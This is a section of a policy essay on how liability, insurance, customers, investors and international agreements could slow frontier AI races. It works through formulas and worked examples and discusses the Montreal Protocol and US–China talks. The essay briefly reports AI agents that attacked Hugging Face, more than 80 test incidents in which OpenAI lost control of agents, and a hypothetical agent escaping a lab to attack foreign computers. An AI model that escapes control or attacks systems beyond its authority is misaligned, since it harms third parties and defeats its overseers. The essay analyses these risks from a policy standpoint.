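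Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most safety work. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives them more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Gan notes that the Justice Department already applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and to work on common standards. Sharing ways to test models should therefore carry less legal risk than agreeing on when to release them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks its contributors the harder question of whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needs special protection.

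A broad exemption would be a poor solution, since companies could use it to protect their profits as well as the public. Felstead suggests that federal agencies could explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Such guidance would help, but it would not stop private lawsuits or bind the states. A law requiring the pause would be a safer way to set a binding limit on speed than a promise among competitors, and it would also cover companies that refused to join.

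## Liability, insurance, customers and investors

A company may also slow down because haste costs it money, even if no law limits its speed and no agreement binds its rivals. If it rushes, it may have to compensate the people it harms or pay more for insurance, and it may lose customers or struggle to raise money from investors.

### How much a developer should pay

Liability makes a developer pay for harm it causes to others. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a developer that must pay for all of the harm can become too cautious. Customers usually value a product at more than they pay for it, so the developer collects only part of the benefit as profit. If it must still pay for all of the harm, it will hold back some products that are worth their risk.

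The company's incentives match society's when

(*D* − *L*)/*L* = *C*/*B*.

A company should pay for the same share of a disaster's harm as the share of the benefit it collects. That gives *L* = *D* × *B*/(*B* + *C*), where *L* is the harm the company pays for, *D* is the total harm, *B* is the company's profit, and *C* is the benefit that customers keep. For example, a company that collects a quarter of the benefit should pay for a quarter of the harm.

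Suppose a safe product would earn a company $1 billion and give customers another $3 billion, while an unsafe one would do $200 billion of harm. The right liability is $50 billion. If the company has to decide without further testing, the highest risk it will accept depends on what it would have to pay:

| Liability | The company launches if the chance of disaster is below |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 9.1% |
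| $50 billion | 2.0% |
| $200 billion | 0.5% |

Society as a whole gains from the launch if the chance of harm is below 2.0 percent, which is also the highest chance the company would accept if it had to pay $50 billion. This condition addresses the company's incentives but not fairness to victims, who would have good reason to object if they recovered only a quarter of their losses. Courts also usually base damages on the harm, not on how much of the benefit the company collected.

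### Where liability falls short

Limited assets weaken liability just as they weaken fines. If the company in the example is worth only $20 billion, it will launch at any risk below 4.8 percent, however much it might legally owe. It also has no financial reason to reduce the damage from a $200 billion disaster unless it can bring its liability below $20 billion.

This limit is less of a problem for the largest companies. Anthropic's first public share sale, in November 2026, valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). If a disaster did $10 trillion of harm, the fear of losing the whole company would be enough of a deterrent if customers gained at least 5.7 times as much as Anthropic earned. Even so, victims would recover at most 15 percent of their losses, and probably much less because the shares would collapse, and nobody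 could sue after a disaster with no survivors.

Victims also have to prove who harmed them. Victims of leaded gasoline had trouble doing this, and victims of a cyberattack might too if the attackers used several companies' models and left no record of which one helped. If victims succeed only one time in ten and a company should expect to pay $50 billion, it has to owe $500 billion each time they win, which is more than the harm itself.

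Even when liability is set correctly, its effect depends on the company's own estimate of the danger. A company that would owe $50 billion for a disaster may launch a product with a 5 percent chance of causing one if it believes the chance is 1 percent. Choi and colleagues cite Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who found that a tax on expected harm falls short because regulators can't observe what developers believe.

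Finally, a race can make companies hurry even when liability is set correctly. In the earlier example of two firms choosing between testing and an early launch, an unsafe launch cost the firms 4.5. That is the right liability if customers gain as much as the firms earn and an unsafe launch causes harm of 9. With this liability, a single owner of both products would wait, but two competing firms both launch early when a lone early launcher keeps 70 percent of the market. Waiting is each firm's best choice regardless of what its rival does only if the liability exceeds 5.6.

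Higher liability can stop a race, but a court would have to know how large the first-mover advantage was. The same liability would make a company without close rivals too cautious. Where governments can't reduce the first-mover advantage, Choi and colleagues suggest regulating risky releases directly. Liability alone is not enough in Gan's model either, because companies would still race for the prize even if they accounted for all the danger they added.

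### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also accuses the company of being a public nuisance, which in law means interfering with rights that a community shares.

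The fixed penalties could be trivial or large, depending on how the court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 for each proven violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If the court instead counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled users, the penalty would be $5 billion.

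Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes in how the company operates. Taking the profits would directly remove the reward for haste, although it is hard to estimate how much a company earns by skimping on a safety test. A court order could change the company's behavior without putting a price on the harm.

A state can also obtain evidence that most victims can't. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, and according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators.

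OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a weak defense of OpenAI's conduct but a fair point about the race, because an order that bound only OpenAI would let its rivals continue as before. If the court ruled that careless testing is a public nuisance, however, rivals would know that they could be held liable too. In early December the case was still new, and California had not yet proved its allegations.

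### What insurers need

An insurer turns a possible future loss into a bill a company pays now. Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of cover, and better precautions would reduce the chance of a full claim from 2 to 1 percent a year. A fair premium would fall by $10 million a year, giving the developer a reason to take the precautions before anything went wrong. This works only if the insurer can tell careful companies from careless ones. Otherwise, insurance can make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for the damage.

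The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. Unlike the steamboat inspectors of 1838, the company had to pay if a boiler it had passed exploded. It is hard to say how much the inspections helped, because comparing insured boilers with uninsured ones would exaggerate the benefit if careful owners were more likely to buy insurance.

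Boilers were also easy to insure because they rarely failed together. If an insurer covered 10,000 boilers, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a $50,000 loss, it could expect about ten explosions a year, costing $500,000. If it instead covered 10,000 businesses that all used the same AI model, a single fault in the model could cost every one of them $50,000. With a one-in-1,000 chance of that fault each year, the average yearly loss would still be $500,000, but the insurer would owe $500 million in a year when the fault occurred.

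Many insurers moved away from covering AI in 2026. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that they seemed to be preparing to exclude it. By September, thousands of general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by outsiders, had a standard exclusion for generative AI, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found that exclusions were also spreading through policies that cover professional mistakes.

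*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a think tank's report that found most insurers' policies didn't mention AI. That leaves room for disputes about who pays. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said broad AI exclusions could also create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, also expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover.

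Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. But when a policy excludes AI or doesn't mention it, the insurer neither prices the risk nor sends inspectors to reduce it. Cover for the worst disasters may not be available at any price. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate."

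The exclusions may still do some good indirectly. They mostly affect businesses that use AI, which must then pay for accidents themselves and so have more reason to demand safer models. But a business can respond only if it knows its policy has an exclusion, and Lucas reports that most haven't checked.

### Customers who pay for safer models

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes one developer that supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. These accidents cost an agency money through fines or a damaged reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can reduce accidents by training the model on more safety data.

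An agency's cost for each sale, before fees, is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* sets how much inadequate safety training adds to it. The agency collects *k* pieces of safety data, and the developer's contribution depends on *n*. The exponent *ρ* is below 1 because the developer's general data suits each agency's work less well than the agency's own data does. Extra data reduces accidents faster when *β* is larger.

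Accidents don't hurt the developer directly, but it pays for safety training because a safer model saves the agencies money, so it can charge them more. The agencies have a further reason to invest in safety, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Competition therefore leads each to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit.

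Suppose the agencies' services are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), *β* is 1, and the agencies do at least some of their own training. By Tsoy's formulas, each agency then aims for 29 percent more safety data than would maximize combined profit if there are two agencies, and 91 percent more if there are five.

However, more competition doesn't always increase safety. It also reduces profits, so each agency gains less from cutting its costs. In the same example, going from two agencies to five lowers the amount of safety data each aims for by about a fifth. If there are enough agencies, the developer may do all the safety training itself, because each improvement it makes helps many customers.

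The developer may still do too little to improve safety. Suppose an improvement would cost it $30 million and save each of five customers $10 million, for a net gain of $20 million. If the developer can negotiate payment for only half of the savings, it collects $25 million, which doesn't cover its cost, so it doesn't make the improvement. The customers would be better off paying the missing $5 million together, but each negotiates separately.

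Tsoy also considers making the developer liable for accidents. If a law merely moves part of the existing liability from the customers to the developer, the developer raises its fees and nobody changes how much they invest in safety. Additional liability increases investment if more training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly reduces profits, and investment may fall.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. A customer such as a travel agency gains little if the developer spends more on keeping experimental agents from breaking into other companies. A developer that spends more on safety also can't charge more for it unless customers can recognize a safer model. Independent test results that customers could compare would help.

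### Investors and the reward for growth

Investors can discourage haste by refusing to fund it, but only if they know about the danger and expect it to lose them money. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's October prospectus describe threats to its business, Nolan reports, and the company told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." On November 18, Anthropic still priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above the expected range (Anthropic, 2026).

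Investors may have considered the danger and decided that the likely growth was worth the risk, so the high price doesn't prove that they ignored the warnings. The price might have been even higher without the risk. But investors can gain from haste even when they understand the danger. Suppose rushing adds a 5 percent chance that a company becomes worthless and otherwise makes it 10 percent more valuable. Its shares are then worth 4.5 percent more on average (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045), regardless of any harm to people outside the company. A catastrophe that wiped out every company would wipe out the careful ones too, so their shares would be no safer against it.

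In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the prospectus has little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second one for the public. A public prospectus would give lawmakers and customers useful information, but it would not make shareholders bear those risks.

Anthropic also has to grow quickly to meet its commitments to buy computing power, and a long pause could ruin it. It had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its commitments came to $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

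Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve itself. Amodei gave that same development as a reason for slowing down.

Anthropic's shareholders have limited power over how cautious the company is. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and its stated public benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board, and the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. This structure makes it harder for shareholders to rush a cautious management or restrain a reckless one.

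Altman gave safety as his reason for postponing OpenAI's public share sale, saying 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" for it (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). This suggests he thinks public shareholders would make cautious decisions harder. But the Hugging Face attack had also made it an awkward time to sell shares. Private investors want growth too, and Basu reported that OpenAI was still seeking private money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

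### How the four checks compare

| | Liability | Insurance | Customers | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Changes the payoff?** | Yes, up to what the company can lose | Yes, if premiums depend on care | Yes, for faults that hurt customers | Yes, but often in favor of speed |
| **Covers every competitor that matters?** | Companies within a court's reach | Only companies that buy it | Only companies with cautious customers | Mostly companies that need outside money |
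| **Makes compliance visible?** | Mostly after someone sues | To the insurer | Only if customers can compare tests | Partly, through prospectuses |
| **Acts in time?** | Only if companies expect to pay | Yes, because premiums come first | Often only after faults appear | Mainly when a company raises money |
| **Stays independent?** | Yes, if courts do | Mostly, because insurers pay for their mistakes | Yes | No, because investors profit from growth |
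| **Costs less than it saves?** | Yes, if the amount is about right | Unclear while AI risks are hard to price | Probably | Unclear |

Liability deserves the most attention from lawmakers because it strengthens the pressure from insurers, customers and investors. A company that never has to pay its victims has little to insure, and its investors lose less when something goes wrong. Lawmakers could also require developers to carry insurance, so that even a small company could pay for a serious accident.

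The Price-Anderson Act requires American nuclear operators to carry private insurance and to share the cost, up to a limit, if one operator's accident exceeds its coverage. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. A similar pool for AI would give rival companies the same reason, though a company could still gain more from winning the race than it would lose by paying its share of an accident's cost.

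## Competition between countries

A common objection to national AI rules is that they slow only the companies they bind. If American companies wait for tests while Chinese companies keep developing AI, the United States gives up its lead and the world may be no safer. In September 2026, President Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Even Amodei, while calling for a slowdown, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

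The objection holds only if China would keep going, the rules would cause a delay long enough to lose the lead, and losing the lead would be worse than the danger the rules prevent. People who agree on the first point can still disagree about the other two.

### A leader and a laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing for a technology that would give one of them a decisive advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see its rival's. In each period, a state can wait, which may bring it to the next level, or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. At level 3, the technology is safe and always works. Below level 3, a state's most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning, but a weaker version that it understands better is less likely to cause a disaster.

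If a disaster occurs, both states lose 1, whichever of them causes it. If no disaster occurs, the winner of the race loses nothing and the other state loses *e*, the enmity between them. Since *e* is below 1, both would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

A simplified case in which the rival does nothing for the moment shows why a state's position matters. Suppose deploying a basic version has a 40 percent chance of ending the race, by victory or disaster. For a state at level 1, that consists of a 30 percent chance of victory and a 10 percent chance of disaster. A state at level 2 knows how to deploy an equally capable version with only a 1 percent chance of disaster.

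- **A laggard at level 1 that expects to lose if it waits.** Waiting costs it *e*. Deploying costs 0.1 + 0.6*e* on average, which is less if *e* is above 0.25.
- **Two states tied at level 2, each with an even chance if it waits.** Waiting costs *e*/2. Deploying costs 0.01 + 0.3*e*, which is less if *e* is above 0.05.

If *e* is 0.2, the laggard waits while it is behind but would deploy if it caught up, so a close race is more dangerous. If *e* is 0.3, the laggard deploys even when it is behind, at a 10 percent risk of disaster. It would run only a 1 percent risk if it caught up, so a close race is safer. A laggard whose technology is too weak to win gives up. With a 2 percent chance of victory instead of 30 percent, it would deploy only if *e* were above 0.83.

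Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model. The most dangerous laggard is one that hates losing and is just capable enough to win by cutting corners. Such a laggard can also make the leader reckless, because winning quickly would end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

Safety research can backfire in this model. In one example, where *e* is 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful versions if the risk is below about 17 percent per attempt. If the risk is above about 20 percent, then in the safest equilibrium both states wait while one is behind, and deploy only the more cautious version if they draw level. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Further safety improvements help once the states are already deploying their most powerful versions, and reducing enmity never makes matters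 worse.

These results assume that the states reach the safest equilibrium available and know exactly how advanced their rival is. The model also fixes the rate of research, so it can't show what a domestic speed limit would do. It shows that keeping a rival behind is not always safe. Restrictions on chip exports might set China back so far that it stopped competing for some military use of AI, or only far enough to make it desperate. Stafford and colleagues warn against trying to adjust the gap based on these results, and suggest that building trust or discouraging both sides from deploying may work better.

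### How much of a lead there is to lose

In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The estimate covers released models. A lead of the same number of months now represents more progress than it used to. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of task a model can handle would nearly quadruple in seven months.

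If a rule slowed American companies by a quarter, they would lose three months of progress a year. Chinese companies that kept up their pace would close a seven-month lead in about 28 months. If American companies halted completely, the lead would be gone in seven months. The objection is much stronger against a long American pause than against a few weeks of testing. Chinese companies would also slow down somewhat if they depend on copying American models. However, a lost lead might be harder to recover if AI were speeding up its own development.

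Chips are a separate advantage. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending his government's export restrictions, so his estimate warrants some caution.

China also regulates AI. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, they have had to label AI-generated content. These rules give officials more control over releases than American federal law does. But they mostly concern political content, and the 2023 rules exempt research and internal use that doesn't serve the public. They don't limit how fast a company improves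 its models, and they aren't evidence that China would match an American limit.

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, an American sprint to get there first could prompt China to start racing. But Chinese leaders could change their minds, and outsiders might not know for some time.

### The Delaware and California effects

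Countries also compete to attract companies. When governments loosen their rules to do this, it is called the "Delaware effect", after the state that Cary accused of favoring managers to earn money from corporate charters. The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite, the "California effect", in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and its market was too big for carmakers to give up. Other states then adopted California's limits, which manufacturers already knew how to meet.

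The evidence suggests that competition between countries can both weaken and strengthen standards. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, studied 135 countries over 18 years and found that countries tended to weaken their labor standards when others did. The pattern was clearer in enforcement than in written laws, and strongest where standards were already weak. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, found that firms were more likely to adopt a voluntary environmental management standard if firms in their country's main export markets had adopted it.

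Much of the difference depends on what a rule applies to. A company can't avoid California's exhaust limits by moving its factory, because rules about products apply where the products are sold. Rules about how a company treats its workers usually apply where the factory is, so the company can avoid them by moving it. A strict market also has less influence if companies can cheaply make a separate version for other markets.

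The EU's AI rules apply to companies with customers in the EU, wherever those companies are based. Training a frontier model twice would be very expensive, so a company might give every customer the version that complies with EU rules. But it can easily release a model elsewhere first. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. The EU's rules are therefore more likely to spread if they govern how a company trains a model than if they govern when it may release one.

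Limits on internal development, like those in the SAFE AI Act, depend more on where a company works, so another country has a reason to offer looser rules. Moving would still be difficult for a frontier developer that needs enormous data centers, scarce chips and thousands of employees. The US government could also make moving less attractive by applying the same rules to any company that sells AI to Americans or buys American chips.

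### The Montreal Protocol

A treaty can level a race between countries if they lose more by staying out than by joining. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and destroy the ozone layer. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members. Later, they also had to stop selling CFCs to non-members and stop importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could keep making CFCs but would lose many of its customers.

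This penalty grows as more countries join. If staying out saves a country 3, and losing all its trade in these goods would cost it 10, joining is the better choice once members account for more than 30 percent of that trade. Below that level, each country does better by waiting. The protocol addressed this by taking effect only after countries that used at least two thirds of the world's supply had ratified it. Every country has since joined, and the economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), credits the trade restrictions with much of the treaty's success.

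Other conditions were unusually favorable. American officials estimated that the cuts would benefit the United States far more than they cost, even if it acted alone, so it hardly faced a prisoner's dilemma. Manufacturers were developing substitutes they could sell. In 1990, richer members also agreed to pay poorer members' extra costs of switching. Members seldom had to use the trade restrictions, so it is hard to say how much the restrictions contributed by themselves.

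CFCs can also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned type had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, without needing permission to enter a factory. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities cracked down.

Access to advanced AI chips could serve the same purpose as access to the CFC market. Only a few companies can make the chips, and members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell them to non-members. But the United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it would have to offer them as a reward for joining. That offer may be losing value. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China was placing few orders even for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy with a license, while it tried to build its own. Selling China better chips would also help it catch up if it later broke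 the agreement.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins for use as weapons. It has no inspection system. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992. Negotiations over an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that the system would not catch cheats and would put companies' secrets at risk.

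The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, because it saw little military use for them. Soviet cheating therefore endangered people, including Soviet citizens, but did not win the Cold War. A country that secretly broke an AI agreement might gain much more, so the lack of inspections is a more serious problem for AI, especially since a laboratory can copy software without leaving physical evidence like a fermentation tank.

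### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at two summits in the fall of 2026. In September, in Washington, they agreed to a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but China still called it AI in its statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

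According to Bessent, the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The table shows what each government could check from the public terms.

| Measure | What the two sides said | What each could check |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** | They will alert each other to serious AI incidents | That the line works, but not that the other side reports everything |
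| **Talks on testing** | They expect to exchange methods for testing models before release | The methods they receive, but not whether developers use them |
| **Military AI** | Humans will be involved in military decisions | Almost nothing from outside |
| **Military crises** | They will sign a memorandum on crisis communications | Whether the other side answers in a crisis |

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Public statements also did not say who would staff it or what would follow an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military agreement would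 work. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation after two seconds is still technically involved in the decision, and a rival country can't see how long the officer took.

The dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*). The agreements could still prevent a disaster. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, a quick warning might persuade China that the attack was an accident. But a warning system would not reduce what either country gains by rushing. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December.

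### What inspectors could see

An agreement to limit speed, like the global step in Amodei's September plan, would need much better evidence. A country can gather some of it without the other side's help. Satellites can find large data centers by their power lines and cooling equipment. Few factories make advanced chips, so tracking chip sales gives a rough idea of how much computing power a country has.

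Other checks require cooperation. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center, read tamper-resistant meters, or examine records of how a company used its computers. These methods would work best for large training runs. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether a data center was serving customers or doing research, to find a project spread across many small sites, or to notice an algorithm that achieved the same result with fewer chips. Governments would also worry that inspectors might steal designs or learn military secrets.

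Imperfect inspections can still deter cheating if the project takes a long time. If inspectors have an independent 10 percent chance each month of noticing a secret project, they will detect it within four months 34 percent of the time and within a year 72 percent of the time. Even the four-month chance exceeds the 32 percent that made cheating unprofitable in Gan's example of two countries. But a project that took only one month would escape detection 90 percent of the time, so faster AI progress makes an agreement harder to police.

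### The case for racing and the case for agreement

Supporters of racing argue that the leading country will have the most influence over how everyone uses AI. In an essay about the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the technology's rules and norms. It thinks the United States and its allies already have a large advantage in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Testifying to the Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

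A big lead can also let a developer be cautious without losing the race, as in *Racing to the precipice*, so American AI companies might slow down more readily with a two-year lead than with a two-month one. A government that agreed to hold back without reliable inspections could find that a rival had secretly continued, as the Soviet Union did after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, and the consequences could be worse this time.

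Opponents of racing doubt that a lead would bring safety. Arbel and Tokson question whether either country can secure a lasting win, and a leading country that feared being overtaken might never use its lead to slow down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and doesn't explain which abilities matter or how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

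The race could also cause a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength. If a country feared that a rival's AI could soon find its submarines and destroy its nuclear deterrent, it might be quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken. And if people lost control of the most advanced AI, it would make little difference which country had built it.

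Much of the disagreement is about how bad losing would be compared with a shared disaster. This example uses illustrative numbers and the payoffs of Stafford and colleagues, multiplied by 100. The chance of disaster is 5 percent if both countries hold back, 15 percent if one races and 25 percent if both do. If there is no disaster, a country that races alone has a 70 percent chance of winning, and if both or neither race, each has a 50 percent chance. The table shows a country's expected loss, so lower is better.

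| | Losing is 30% as bad as a disaster | Losing is 60% as bad as a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 19 | 34 |
| **It races alone** | 23 | 30 |
| **It holds back alone** | 33 | 51 |
| **Both race** | 36 | 48 |

In the first column, each country does better by holding back, no matter what its rival does. American restraint would then make sense even if China kept racing. The second column is a prisoner's dilemma, which only an agreement that changes the payoffs can solve. With these numbers, the first case gives way to the second when losing is about 45 percent as bad as a disaster.

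The strongest argument for racing therefore also supports an enforceable agreement, because the countries that most fear losing can't stop by themselves. That doesn't mean such an agreement is possible. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together."

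### The six questions

| | Montreal Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention | US–China steps of 2026 | Inspected limit on large AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Changes the payoff?** | Yes: outsiders lost trade | Barely | No | Yes, if cheats lost chips or the rival's restraint |
| **Covers every competitor that matters?** | Eventually every country | Most countries, on paper | The two leading countries | Only if China and the United States both join |
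| **Makes compliance visible?** | Yes, partly through the air | No | Hardly | For large data centers, less so for small projects |
| **Acts in time?** | After some damage, but before the worst | Yes, on paper | Useful in an emergency | Only if preparations start early |
| **Stays independent?** | Outside scientists can measure emissions | No inspectors | Each government reports on itself | Depends on who inspects |
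| **Costs less than it saves?** | Yes, by a wide margin | Cheap, but offered false assurance | Probably | Depends on the danger and the secrets exposed |

The United States could start preparing for an inspected limit without waiting for China. Chip meters and resident evaluators would help enforce a domestic law, and the United States could later use their records to show a foreign government that American companies were complying. A domestic speed limit could begin with short waits that give up little of the American lead, then become stricter if China accepted comparable inspections. The prospect of a stricter American limit would give China a reason to agree, and starting with short waits would limit what the United States lost if China refused.
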